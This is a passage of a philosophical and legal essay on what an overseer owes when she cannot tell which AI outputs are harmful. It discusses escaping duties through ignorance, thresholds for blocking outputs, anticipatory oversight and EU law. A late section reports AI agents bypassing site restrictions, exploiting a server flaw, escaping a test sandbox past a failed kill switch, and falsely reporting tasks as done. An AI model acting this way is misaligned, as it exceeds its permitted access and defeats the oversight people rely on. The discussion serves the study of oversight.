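If duties depend on what a person can know, she might try to escape one by making sure she never finds out about it. Sorensen raised this objection to the access principle in *Unknowable Obligations*. Sider discusses it using the example of an heir who worries that his parents' will requires him to give part of his inheritance to charity. He burns the will without reading it. Nothing else could have created the duty, so he can no longer learn whether he has it. According to the access principle, he now has no duty to donate.

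Sider accepts this result. He thinks that once the will is gone, it no longer seems wrong for the heir to keep the money. The access principle still allows that the heir had a duty to donate *before* he burned the will, and a duty not to burn it. It would be objectionable to deny either duty. He could have learned of the first by reading the will, and he could also have known of the second.

A manager at the clinic might switch off the fault log because they suspected it would expose dangerous answers. On Sider's account, nobody would then have a duty to pick out number 62, but the manager would have violated a duty to leave the log running.

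This way of escaping a duty works better under the access principle than under prospectivism. The heir can't know that he owes money to charity, but he was worried enough to burn the will. On his evidence, there is still some chance that part of the inheritance was meant for others, and that may favour giving some of it away. In the clinic, switching off the log can even make the overseer's duty more demanding. With the log, she could have blocked only number 62, but without it she ought to block the whole batch if the injury is grave.

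If the injury is only a tenth as bad, the trick does work on the prospectivist view. With the log, the overseer would have passed the ninety-nine useful answers and blocked the harmful one, for a total of 99. Without it, her evidence favours passing everything, which is worth 99 − 20 = 79, so she no longer has an evidence-relative duty to block number 62. But the manager has made each such batch worth 20 less, so prospectivists can still say that he ought to have left the log on, unless its drawbacks outweighed that loss.

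### Hiding one duty behind another

Sorensen expected a reply like Sider's. If there is a duty not to burn the will, someone might also arrange not to know about that duty. We would then need a further duty not to remain ignorant of it, and so on without end. Bondar makes the same objection to a general rule that people must not make their obligations unknowable, since the rule is itself an obligation that someone could try to make unknowable.

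In the clinic, the manager might switch off the log without reading the policy that forbids it. Earlier, he might have skipped the training session that would have told him there was a policy. Sider answers that each addition makes a new story in which the manager could have known of some duty before he made himself ignorant, so no single story refutes the access principle. Sorensen objects that by the tenth step the duty would be so remote that violating it would hardly explain why the person's conduct seems so bad. Sider doubts that anyone could describe a tenth step, and adds that before the ignorance began, the person could still have learned of all his duties, including the original one.

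In *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?*, Bruno (2024) takes the regress more seriously. He notes Jan Willem Wieland's suggestion that a person could avoid all these higher duties at once by staying away from moral philosophy. Wieland's solution is a duty that forbids people to make either the original duty or itself unknowable. Bruno replies that such a duty helps only if shirkers can know about it from the start, and few people outside this debate would think of it.

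Bruno's own solution is that shirkers deserve blame for knowingly taking a moral risk. He imagines Terry, who unsubscribes from a pop singer's posts when she starts writing about moral causes, because he doesn't want to learn that his habits are wrong. The next day the singer reveals that a brand of trainers uses child labour, and a week later Terry buys a pair. By then he has no reasonable way of finding out about the child labour. But when he unsubscribed, he already suspected that the posts might reveal duties he would prefer not to know about, so he knowingly took a moral risk. Bruno compares him with people in Berlin who throw lit fireworks into subway entrances on New Year's Eve. They don't know that they will hurt anyone, but this doesn't excuse them, because they know that they might.

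By contrast, Tammy skips the evening news to keep her mind clear for an exam, and so misses the same information. She has no reason to expect anything morally important in the broadcast, so she isn't a shirker. This comparison is a better test of the manager's conduct than an endless series of duties. If he switched off the log because he was afraid of what it would show, he already had the suspicion that makes him blameworthy. A manager who deletes old logs to protect patients' privacy may be making a mistake, but he isn't shirking.

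Bruno also distinguishes avoiding knowledge from giving up control. Suppose Leroy has promised to go to a party. If he locks himself in his basement and flushes away the key, he gives up his ability to keep the promise. If he instead takes a pill that makes him forget it, he might still turn up. A clinic that disconnects the block button likewise makes blocking impossible, but if it disconnects the log instead, the overseer could still block number 62 by luck. Disconnecting the log is wrong because it puts patients at risk, even if it doesn't strictly prevent anyone from doing their duty.

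Choosing a less legible system, one whose workings tell the overseer less, is harder to judge. Suppose one system gives ten dangerous answers in every thousand, but its written reasoning exposes eight of them, so two get through. Another prints no reasoning and gives only one dangerous answer in every thousand. The clinic could reasonably choose the second system, even though its overseer could not recognise any of the dangerous answers. If the two were equally dangerous and the clinic chose the one without reasoning so that nobody could say it had been warned, its choice would be like Terry's.

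A manager can also appoint a reviewer who isn't competent to judge the answers. The reviewer may do her best, and her duties on a given day depend on what she can work out. But the manager can't use her ignorance as his excuse if he suspected that a qualified person would find problems. Bruno recounts an exchange from the Watergate scandal. A campaign treasurer asked the finance chairman, Maurice Stans, why a colleague wanted $83,000, and Stans answered that he would rather not know and that the treasurer would rather not know either. An overseer whose employer responds to her questions this way has reason to worry about the system, even though she has learned nothing about any particular answer it gave.

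### When people are to blame for not knowing

Zimmerman sets a much more demanding condition for blaming someone who acts in ignorance. Alvarez and Littlejohn set out his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A person who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame only for what she controls.
3. She doesn't directly control whether she is ignorant. At most, she controls earlier acts that could have prevented it, such as opening a file.
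4. If she didn't realise that an earlier act was wrong, the same argument applies to that act.
5. So she is to blame only if her ignorance goes back to something she did while believing it to be wrong.

Zimmerman calls this conclusion the "origination thesis". *Perspectives on Ignorance from Moral and Social Philosophy*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes him as requiring "an instance of willing wrongdoing" at the origin. Robichaud's (2025) review of Zimmerman's book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* points out that this would overturn many everyday judgments, since most ignorance doesn't seem to begin with someone knowingly doing wrong.

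On this view, a manager who switched off the log to save storage space, without thinking of the patients, would be blameless. So would a technician who forgot to turn it back on after maintenance. George Sher criticises the broader idea that people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. According to *Who Knew?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that this idea would excuse forgetfulness, poor judgment and lack of moral insight. One of his examples is Joliet, who panics when she hears noises downstairs and accidentally shoots her son.

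Alvarez and Littlejohn reject line 1 and offer an example that closely resembles the clinic's batch. In it, you have listed ten things you think you ought to do today. Your guardian angel tells you that nine of them are duties but that you ought not to do the other. You no longer believe of any particular item that you ought to do it. The angel offers to tell you which item is forbidden, but you decline and do all ten. You never believed that any particular act was wrong, or that it was wrong to refuse the angel's help. Zimmerman's argument therefore seems to excuse you, although you are plainly to blame.

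Zimmerman could answer that you knew the list contained something wrong, so you knew that doing everything on it would involve wrongdoing. This is a good reply to the example as it stands, but it no longer applies if the angel says only that one item is probably forbidden, and again offers to check. You could then do all ten without believing you were doing anything wrong. Refusing the offer would still be inexcusable if accepting it required no sacrifice and the forbidden act might hurt someone.

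An overseer behaves in much the same way if she has a batch waiting and nothing else to do, but turns down a colleague's offer to show her the fault log. She knows that the log might show which answer would injure a patient, and her indifference to that is enough to make her blameworthy, even if she just finds the log tedious and doesn't think she is doing wrong.

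## What must an overseer do when she cannot tell which outputs are harmful?

An overseer who accepts her colleague's offer and reads the fault log may still be unable to tell which of the answers in front of her are dangerous. Suppose she has studied everything the clinic can show her and still knows only roughly how often the system gives dangerous answers. Prospectivists think this settles what she ought to do with each answer. Objectivists who follow Graham can use the same calculations to work out how a conscientious person would act, as they could in the example of two outputs, one of them harmful.

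### When the risk is high enough to block

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful answer reaches a patient, and *B* the benefit if a good one does. Blocking an answer is worth 0, and passing it has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. She ought to block it when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

or in other words when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*). If a useful answer counts as 1 and a serious injury as −500, this threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2 percent.

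| Chance that an answer is harmful | Expected value of passing it | What she ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 | Pass it |
| 1% | 0.99 − 5 = −4.01 | Block it |

At the lower rate, a thousand answers will on average help 999 patients and injure one, for a total of 499. At the higher rate they will help 990 and injure ten, for a total of −4,010.

*B* and *H* measure the difference between passing an answer and blocking it, so they depend on what happens to a patient whose answer is blocked. If he can telephone a nurse an hour later, the system saves him only an hour, and *B* might be 0.1. Passing an answer with a 0.1 percent risk is then worth about 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the overseer ought to block it. If he needs instructions at once and has nobody else to ask, *B* might be as large as *H*, and she ought to pass any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. A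 clinic can therefore change what its overseer ought to do by hiring a nurse to answer the telephone, even if the AI system stays the same.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the overseer could use a check that catches 70 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, about 100 of every 100,000 answers are harmful. The check flags 70 of these and 4,995 good answers, so the chance that a flagged answer is harmful is 70 in 5,065, or about 1.4 percent. If she assumed that a flagged answer was harmful, she would nearly always be wrong, but she ought to block it anyway because 1.4 percent is about seven times the threshold for blocking. She ought to pass unflagged answers, because their risk is only 0.03 percent.

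| Policy for 100,000 answers | Good answers that reach patients | Harmful answers that reach patients | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass everything | 99,900 | 100 | 49,900 |
| Pass only what the check does not flag | 94,905 | 30 | 79,905 |

The check raises the expected value of each answer from about 0.50 to 0.80. If its drawbacks amount to less than 0.30 per answer, her evidence favours obtaining it, and on the prospectivist view she ought to do so if she can. The same reasoning favoured the rescuers' telephone call about the miners.

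Often the main drawback of the check is the time it takes. If the clinic sends only answers that she has processed, slowing her down means fewer patients get answers. The check is still worth using if she gets through at least about 62 percent as many answers as before, since 0.62 × 0.80 is about 0.50. If it halved her output, she ought not to use it.

An accurate check can also be useless. If 1 percent of answers were harmful, the same check would miss 300 of the 1,000 harmful answers in 100,000. Passing the unflagged answers would be worth 94,050 − 150,000 = −55,950, so she ought to block everything, with or without the check. At very low rates of harm, she ought to pass even the flagged answers. With these values, the check improves her decisions only if the rate of harm is between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 160. It is worth most, about 0.65 per answer, when the rate is close to the threshold.

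The clinic can value the overseer's own reading of the answers as a check in the same way. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets flagged about 45 percent of errors and 18 percent of correct answers. If she did only as well as they did, her reading would add about 0.05 to the value of each answer when the rate of harm is 0.1 percent. A clinic in that position should look for a better check before it hires a second reader.

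She can also hold an answer for a specialist to review. If the specialist is always right, reviewing a flagged answer is worth about 0.99, because the answer is almost certainly a good one she would otherwise have blocked. Reviewing an unflagged answer is worth about 0.16, the expected harm it avoids. If the specialist has time for only a few answers, she ought to send him flagged ones. If the burden of each review is below 0.16 on the same scale, she ought to send him everything.

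### Where the calculation strains

All of this assumes that she knows the rate of harm. With a new system, her evidence might show only that the rate is between 0.05 and 0.5 percent. Passing an answer is worth 0.75 at the bottom of that range and −1.5 at the top. She would block everything if she either treated the two extremes as equally likely or prepared for the worse one. But she has no evidence that they are equally likely, and preparing for the worst is a policy about risk that her evidence doesn't require.

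With the check, she no longer needs to know where in the range the true rate lies, a benefit the earlier figures don't show. If she blocks flagged answers and passes the rest, each answer is worth 0.87 at the bottom of the range and 0.20 at the top. Throughout the range, this policy does better than blocking everything.

She could also try to narrow the range by having specialists examine stored answers before any patient sees them. If the rate were at the threshold of 0.2 percent, a run of 1,500 answers with none harmful would occur only about one time in twenty, so such a run would be fairly good evidence that the rate was lower. If even specialists can't recognise the dangerous answers, the clinic can learn the rate only by exposing somebody to the risk.

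The problem is much worse when the possible loss is catastrophic. Suppose a harmful output could do ten million times as much harm as a good one does good. The threshold for blocking is then about one in ten million, and the overseer would need to see some 30 million harmless outputs in a row to have evidence of the same strength. Nobody will have that for a new system, so she must rely on someone's judgement. But two judges who both regard an output as almost certainly safe will give her opposite verdicts if one puts the risk at one in a million and the other at one in a hundred million. Giving the catastrophe an infinite value doesn't help, because she could then pass nothing that carried the slightest risk, and if blocking could also lead to a catastrophe by some remote route, she couldn't block anything either.

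An overseer who cannot tell which outputs are harmful can usually still tell that passing an output is irreversible, while a held output can be released later. If she expects better evidence next month, she can hold the output now and release it then, with a month's delay. That favours holding even when she can't put a number on the risk, provided that better evidence is really on its way and nobody is in danger while they wait.

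Rights raise a different difficulty. In the sums above, 999 small benefits outweigh one grave injury, but the injured patient receives none of those benefits. This may be acceptable if every patient has agreed to the same small risk for the same likely benefit. It is harder to accept if the risk falls on someone else, such as other road users when an answer wrongly tells a patient that he can drive after taking a sedative.

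An overseer could give more weight to such injuries, but no finite value of *H* can represent a right that no number of small benefits can outweigh. She would do better to set a limit first and add up benefits only among the options that respect it. Suppose nobody may expose a bystander to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury without consent. An unflagged answer carries a risk of about 1 in 3,200, so if the injury would fall on a bystander, she ought to block the answer even though its expected value is positive. To bring unflagged answers within the limit, the check would have to catch about 91 percent of harmful answers instead of 70. The limit still needs a justification that can't come from this calculation.

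### Duties that arise before the first answer

In the cases so far, the system is already running when the overseer makes her choice. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that much of the work of oversight should be done before the system runs. They focus on AI agents, where approving every step would defeat the purpose of delegating, and reviewing the overall pattern afterwards would be too late to prevent harm.

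The paper's main example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Over a week it declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, but most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The harm, neglect of students, comes from the refusals taken together, so a reviewer who checked each one separately would have found nothing to block.

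Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer draw up a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It covers the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the considerations it should follow when no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person. She then inspects what the agent has done, revises the agenda and repeats the process. They don't intend this process to replace intervention while the agent is working, since the agenda includes conditions for human intervention.

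An overseer who can't recognise harmful outputs can often recognise the *kinds* of output that tend to be harmful. Suppose 1 percent of the clinic's answers are dangerous, which is enough that she ought to block them all. A fifth of the questions are about medication, and according to follow-up records, these produce nine in ten of the dangerous answers. The risk is then 4.5 percent for answers about medication but only 0.125 percent for the others, which is below the threshold. If the clinic sends every medication question to a pharmacist and lets the system answer the rest, the system's answers are worth about 0.30 per question asked, compared with 0 for blocking everything. Adding the check, which was worthless at a 1 percent rate, raises that figure to 0.61.

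Baum and colleagues hold that, for someone who deploys an agent, the duty to guard against harm is the duty to maintain such an agenda. People have such duties because of their roles. Drivers, for example, must guard against collisions, and surgeons against injuries during operations. The agenda records what a person's roles require her to protect, and she need do nothing more in that role than maintain it. But she must make a real effort to do so, and if nobody can genuinely oversee a system, the same duty requires her to put off using it.

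Baum and colleagues set three conditions for overseeing a system in this way. The overseer must be able to express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, not only as a fixed list of rules. She must be able to read the record of what the agent did against the agenda. And her revisions must reliably change how the agent behaves. They doubt that present agents meet these conditions, citing tests by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. They conclude that if high-risk agents can't meet the conditions, companies should wait until the agents can.

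This is stricter than expected value alone would support. At a 0.1 percent rate of harm, the clinic's system does more good than harm even if nobody can understand its records, and withholding a thousand answers loses about 499 in value. But this calculation depends on knowing the rate of harm. If nobody can read the records of an agent's work and victims don't notice its failures, nobody can measure how often it does harm, and the absence of complaints is poor evidence of safety. Deferral is much easier to defend for a system like that than for one whose injuries would show up in a follow-up survey.

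Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also hold that the main duty arises before the harm. They deny that AI creates "responsibility gaps", because some harms are accidents for which blame isn't fitting, and for others somebody is indirectly to blame, like a drunk who could have prevented a mishap while he was sober. They think we should worry instead about "control gaps", where an agent can bring things about but lacks the moral control it ought to have, or at least to imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They propose a "duty of moral control", which requires people to close such gaps until the remaining risks are morally acceptable.

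The clinic has a control gap even though it employs an overseer. Its AI system determines what patients read but presumably can't respond to moral reasons. The overseer can respond to them, but she doesn't know which answers they count against. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four remedies: human control, safety engineering, social control and, if possible, giving the machine its own moral agency. A fixed limit on the doses the system can recommend, which is a form of safety engineering, might protect patients better than a second overseer who sees no more than the first.

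Their duty resembles a limit on risk more than a sum of benefits and harms, so it fits the bystander's case better than the threshold does. Like any limit on risk, it can be applied only after deciding which risks are acceptable. For patients who benefit from a system and have agreed to use it, comparing *pH* with (1 − *p*)*B* is one reasonable way to decide.

### What one reviewer can be expected to do

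These duties look excessive if they all fall on the person who reads the answers. Suppose she has ninety seconds for each answer, didn't choose the system, and has no budget. She can't commission a check or rewrite the system's instructions. If "ought" implies "can", she has no duty to do these things, however much they would help.

She can still ask for the means to check them. If the clinic sends 1,000 answers a day, the check described above would gain about 300 a day before its costs. Even a request with only a 1 percent chance of succeeding would be worth 3 for each day the check was in use, which surely outweighs the effort of writing an email. She can also refuse to record answers as checked when she has no means of checking them. This takes no expertise, and it stops other people from relying on an assurance she can't give. But once she has asked the right person and been refused,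 it would be harsh to require her to keep asking every morning. Her duty is then to decide, on the evidence she has, whether to block or pass that day's batch.

The duty to obtain a check belongs mainly to the clinic, which can pay for one. Baum and colleagues similarly hold that the organisation using a system has a duty to assign a competent overseer, and that the company supplying it has a duty to make oversight possible. They also warn that a system which demands constant attention from an unsupported person will fail in practice, however well designed it is, and they treat the time the overseer needs as non-negotiable.

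However, their account is developed for a single person who directs an agent and writes its agenda. It needs further work before it can cover cases where several people share the decisions or an institution is in charge, as in most clinics. The head of a research group can revise her secretary's instructions the day she notices the neglected students, but a reviewer who notices a pattern in the clinic's answers can only report it. Applying the account to the reviewer unchanged would therefore give her too large a share of the duty.

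Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish "operators", who run a system, from "enablers", who create and maintain it, including designers, manufacturers and regulators. Fully autonomous machines have enablers but no operators, so if there is a duty to close their control gaps, enablers must bear it. The clinic's reviewer is an operator, and she can close the gap only crudely, by blocking everything. The duty of moral control would therefore be too demanding if a clinic could discharge it by appointing her, but not if it falls on people in proportion to what they can change.

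Kiener's view makes a different demand. As Baum and colleagues explain it, a person is *answerable* for a harm if others are entitled to ask her for her reasons, and she can be answerable without being blameworthy. She may reply that she was justified, that she has an excuse, that preventing the harm was not part of her role, or that she didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the harm or apologise. Kiener thinks that answerability can be "strict", a legal term for responsibility that doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence, so a person may have to answer for a harm even if she did everything right.

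David Shoemaker disagrees because he ties answerability to a person's judgement. On his view, she is answerable for a harm only if it would be fitting for her to review and change how she deliberates. If she was careful and could not have foreseen the harm, she has nothing to change. He adds that she must have had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. Kiener accepts this last point but argues that an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type counts as such an opportunity, even if she had no chance to notice the danger at the time.

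In the clinic, the patient injured by answer 62 could ask the overseer why she passed it. The overseer might reply that one answer in a thousand was dangerous, that she couldn't tell which, that blocking them all would have done more harm, and that she had asked for a better check in March. She could explain this in a few minutes without admitting fault. Giving the explanation concedes a point to objectivists, because the patient's claim to it depends on the injury and not on what anyone knew. Prospectivists can accept this and still deny that the overseer acted wrongly.

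Strict answerability becomes a heavier burden if the clinic sends the overseer to face every injured patient. Having to account for oneself repeatedly is hard even when nobody assigns blame. Kiener's argument suggests a limit, because it rests on having had an earlier chance to take precautions. The manager who chose the system and set the quota had ample chance to do so, while the overseer had hardly any, and many of Shoemaker's doubts still apply to her. Baum and colleagues say that responsibility is not a pie, so the clinic doesn't become less answerable because she is answerable too. They don't say in what order people should be called on to answer, but it seems fair to begin with whoever could have done most to prevent the harm.

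### Two companies that held back

In the autumn of 2026, two large AI developers each stopped an activity useful to them without knowing which of their models' future actions would be harmful. One was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

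Anthropic knew of no serious damage when it did this. It described the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal, and considered them significantly less severe than incidents it had disclosed in July and September. But it also had reason to distrust its own searches. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, it discovered a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

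Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. At that rate, cutting off web access would meet the threshold only if an incident was about 47,000 times as bad as a connected test was useful. But *B* is only what the company loses by disconnecting the test. In the four serious incidents it would have lost nothing, because the tests were supposed to run offline and someone had connected them by mistake. For other tests, stored copies of web pages might do nearly as well as live ones. If so, cutting access was right even if the risk was very small, and the company didn't need a precise estimate to see this.

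OpenAI twice held back work on its coming model Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was pausing work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cites "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, along with a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* concludes that the model does meet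 the threshold.

The later tests confirmed the suspicion, but slowing down in August was justified without them. If the tests had cleared Astra, a prospectivist would still say the company had been right to wait for them, given what it knew and how much harm such a model could do. An objectivist might have to call the delay a blameless mistake.

OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, five days after one of its agents got out of a restricted test environment and reached an outside service. The Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) says that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff responded to the alert three minutes later. OpenAI regarded the incident as less severe than earlier ones but still stopped training and evaluating its newest models, while ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. *OpenAI pauses training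 of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that the company was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again.

OpenAI's main difficulty in September was stopping the agent, not recognising the danger. The alarm had worked, but according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch had failed. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the staff had epistemic access to the danger but lacked causal power over it. The company also decided not to restart the training run that had produced the agent, although, as 北京商报 reports, the run's reward system already penalised escapes of this kind. Instead, it chose to begin a new run with more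 measures to keep the model to its task. This is close to blocking a whole batch, because the company gave up everything useful in the run over a fault it had not managed to train out.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

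OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that training takes place offline, that monitors automatically halt a job if a model reaches the internet, and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures would limit the damage from harmful actions that nobody recognised in advance.

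A safety case has weaknesses. The company that wants to run the system usually writes it, and "acceptably safe" needs a threshold, like any other decision about risk. But it suits situations in which nobody knows the probability of harm, because it makes the lack of good evidence a reason to wait. If the clinic adopted this practice, the manager would have to show that a batch was safe enough to send, and the overseer could hold it without showing that any particular answer was dangerous.

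## Do present laws tie oversight duties to facts or to evidence?

The European Union has adopted a rule, not yet binding, that organisations must stop using a high-risk AI system once they have reason to think it may be dangerous. The rule is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and resembles holding a batch of answers without proof against any one of them. Under EU law on defective products, by contrast, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm that nobody in the company had any reason to expect.

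### Reason to suspend

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. If the clinic's system counts as high-risk, the clinic is its deployer. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires deployers to suspend a system when they "have reason to consider" that using it as instructed "may result in that AI system presenting a risk". They must also, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the public authority that supervises the market.

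This duty is evidence-relative. Suppose the clinic suspends the system because three patients report overdoses after following its answers. An investigation then finds that the system was sound and that a pharmacy had mislabelled some bottles. The clinic did what the Act requires, because the reports gave it reason to suspect the system. If the system had been dangerous but nobody at the clinic had seen any sign of danger, the clinic would have had no duty to suspend it. Under a fact-relative rule, the clinic would have had a duty to suspend the system in the second case but not in the first.

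The evidence need not be strong, since the duty requires only a reason to consider that a system *may* present a risk, not a reason to believe that it does. Article 26 sets a higher bar for serious incidents, which deployers must report immediately once they "have identified" them.

Article 79(1) of the Act takes its definition of risk from product-safety law, under which a product presents a risk only if it could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The clinic therefore has to decide how much danger is acceptable before it can apply the rule, much as its overseer had to weigh injuries against useful answers.

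The clinic must suspend the whole system, not a particular answer, so it can't excuse itself by saying that its overseer couldn't find number 62. It knows enough to have this duty if it has reason to think that the system injures one patient in a hundred and that this risk is unacceptable.

The wording leaves open whether a clinic "has" a reason that is recorded in a log nobody has read. But Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A clinic that did not read its log because it wanted to avoid bad news would probably breach the duty to monitor, however "has" is interpreted.

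### Knowledge that the provider must supply

Deployers monitor a system on the basis of its instructions for use, so what they have reason to consider depends largely on what the provider has told them. The European Commission's *Article 14* deals with this dependence. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. They must also supply each system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

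- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- bring it to a safe halt

Sterz and colleagues would class understanding and interpretation as epistemic access, and overriding and halting as causal power.

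On this wording, a provider's duty depends on the facts, including facts about what other people are able to know. A provider acting in good faith might have excellent evidence that clinicians understand its warnings, but if it is mistaken, it has not enabled them to understand the system. Because the provider is responsible for making the deployer's evidence good, it is more reasonable to judge the deployer by that evidence.

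### When the duties begin

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law. Legislators said they postponed the articles because technical standards and guidance were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

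A system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new duties unless its design later changes significantly. The amending regulation extends this exemption to further units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. But a private clinic that installed an opaque system in 2027 might use it for years without Article 14 or Article 26 applying. The European Commission may also limit the requirements of Article 14, but not Article 26, for Annex I systems where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

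### Defects that nobody could have found

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

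The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, and its recitals, the numbered reasons printed before the articles, treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Opacity can help the claimant. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume a defect that she has shown to be likely, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The patient injured by answer 62 might face another obstacle, because the recitals exclude mere information from the definition of a product. The manufacturer could argue that bad advice is only information, and the patient would reply that the defective product is the system that generated it.

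A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. Under the recitals, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. The EU's Court of Justice had read the 1985 directive similarly. It held that producers are presumed to have been informed of the relevant knowledge, provided that knowledge was accessible, in a passage quoted in Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence*.

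The defence therefore depends on what anyone could have known, not on the evidence the liable company had. Suppose the clinic's system sometimes confuses grams with milligrams.

| Where the evidence of the fault is | Must the clinic suspend the system? | Can the manufacturer use the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| In complaints the clinic has received | Yes, if the risk is more than acceptable | Probably not |
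| In the manufacturer's unpublished tests | Not until the clinic has some sign of it | No |
| In an accessible research paper that neither has read | Probably not | No |
| Nowhere, and nobody could have found it | No | Yes, where national law allows the defence |

The two standards differ most clearly in the third row. An unread paper gives the clinic no obvious reason to stop, but it is enough to defeat the manufacturer's defence. A paper published after the sale may be enough too, because the directive also covers the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control. That period lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

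The defence concerns whether a defect in the product could be discovered, and a product that gives dangerous advice once in a hundred answers may be defective as a whole. If ordinary testing would have revealed that rate, the manufacturer can't rely on the fact that nobody could tell which answers, such as number 62, were dangerous.

EU countries may opt out of the defence. They can keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of product, if the rules are proportionate and serve a public interest. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Finland's draft law omits it. Germany's draft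 makes an exception for genetic engineering, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and in September Baird (2026) knew of no public progress in five of them, including Spain and Greece.

### Paying without having done wrong

Under this directive, a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect that none of its own evidence revealed. This doesn't establish objectivism, because owing compensation doesn't show that the manufacturer breached a duty. The recitals describe liability without fault as a fair way to apportion the risks of modern production, and a company can bear its fair share of a risk without having done anything wrong.

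The directive explicitly separates liability from duty in its treatment of software updates. A manufacturer may be liable for harm caused by its failure to supply a security update, yet the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades". Some countries go further and compensate people harmed by medicines that weren't defective. These payments show only that the community didn't want patients to bear the loss alone.

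An objectivist might reply that selling a defective product wrongs the buyer, who was entitled to a safe one, and that the payment makes up for this wrong. This is possible, and Bruno's account of rights against harm would support part of it. But the explanation has to come from a theory of rights and not from the directive, which imposes the same liability whether or not that theory is true.

### An overseer in name only

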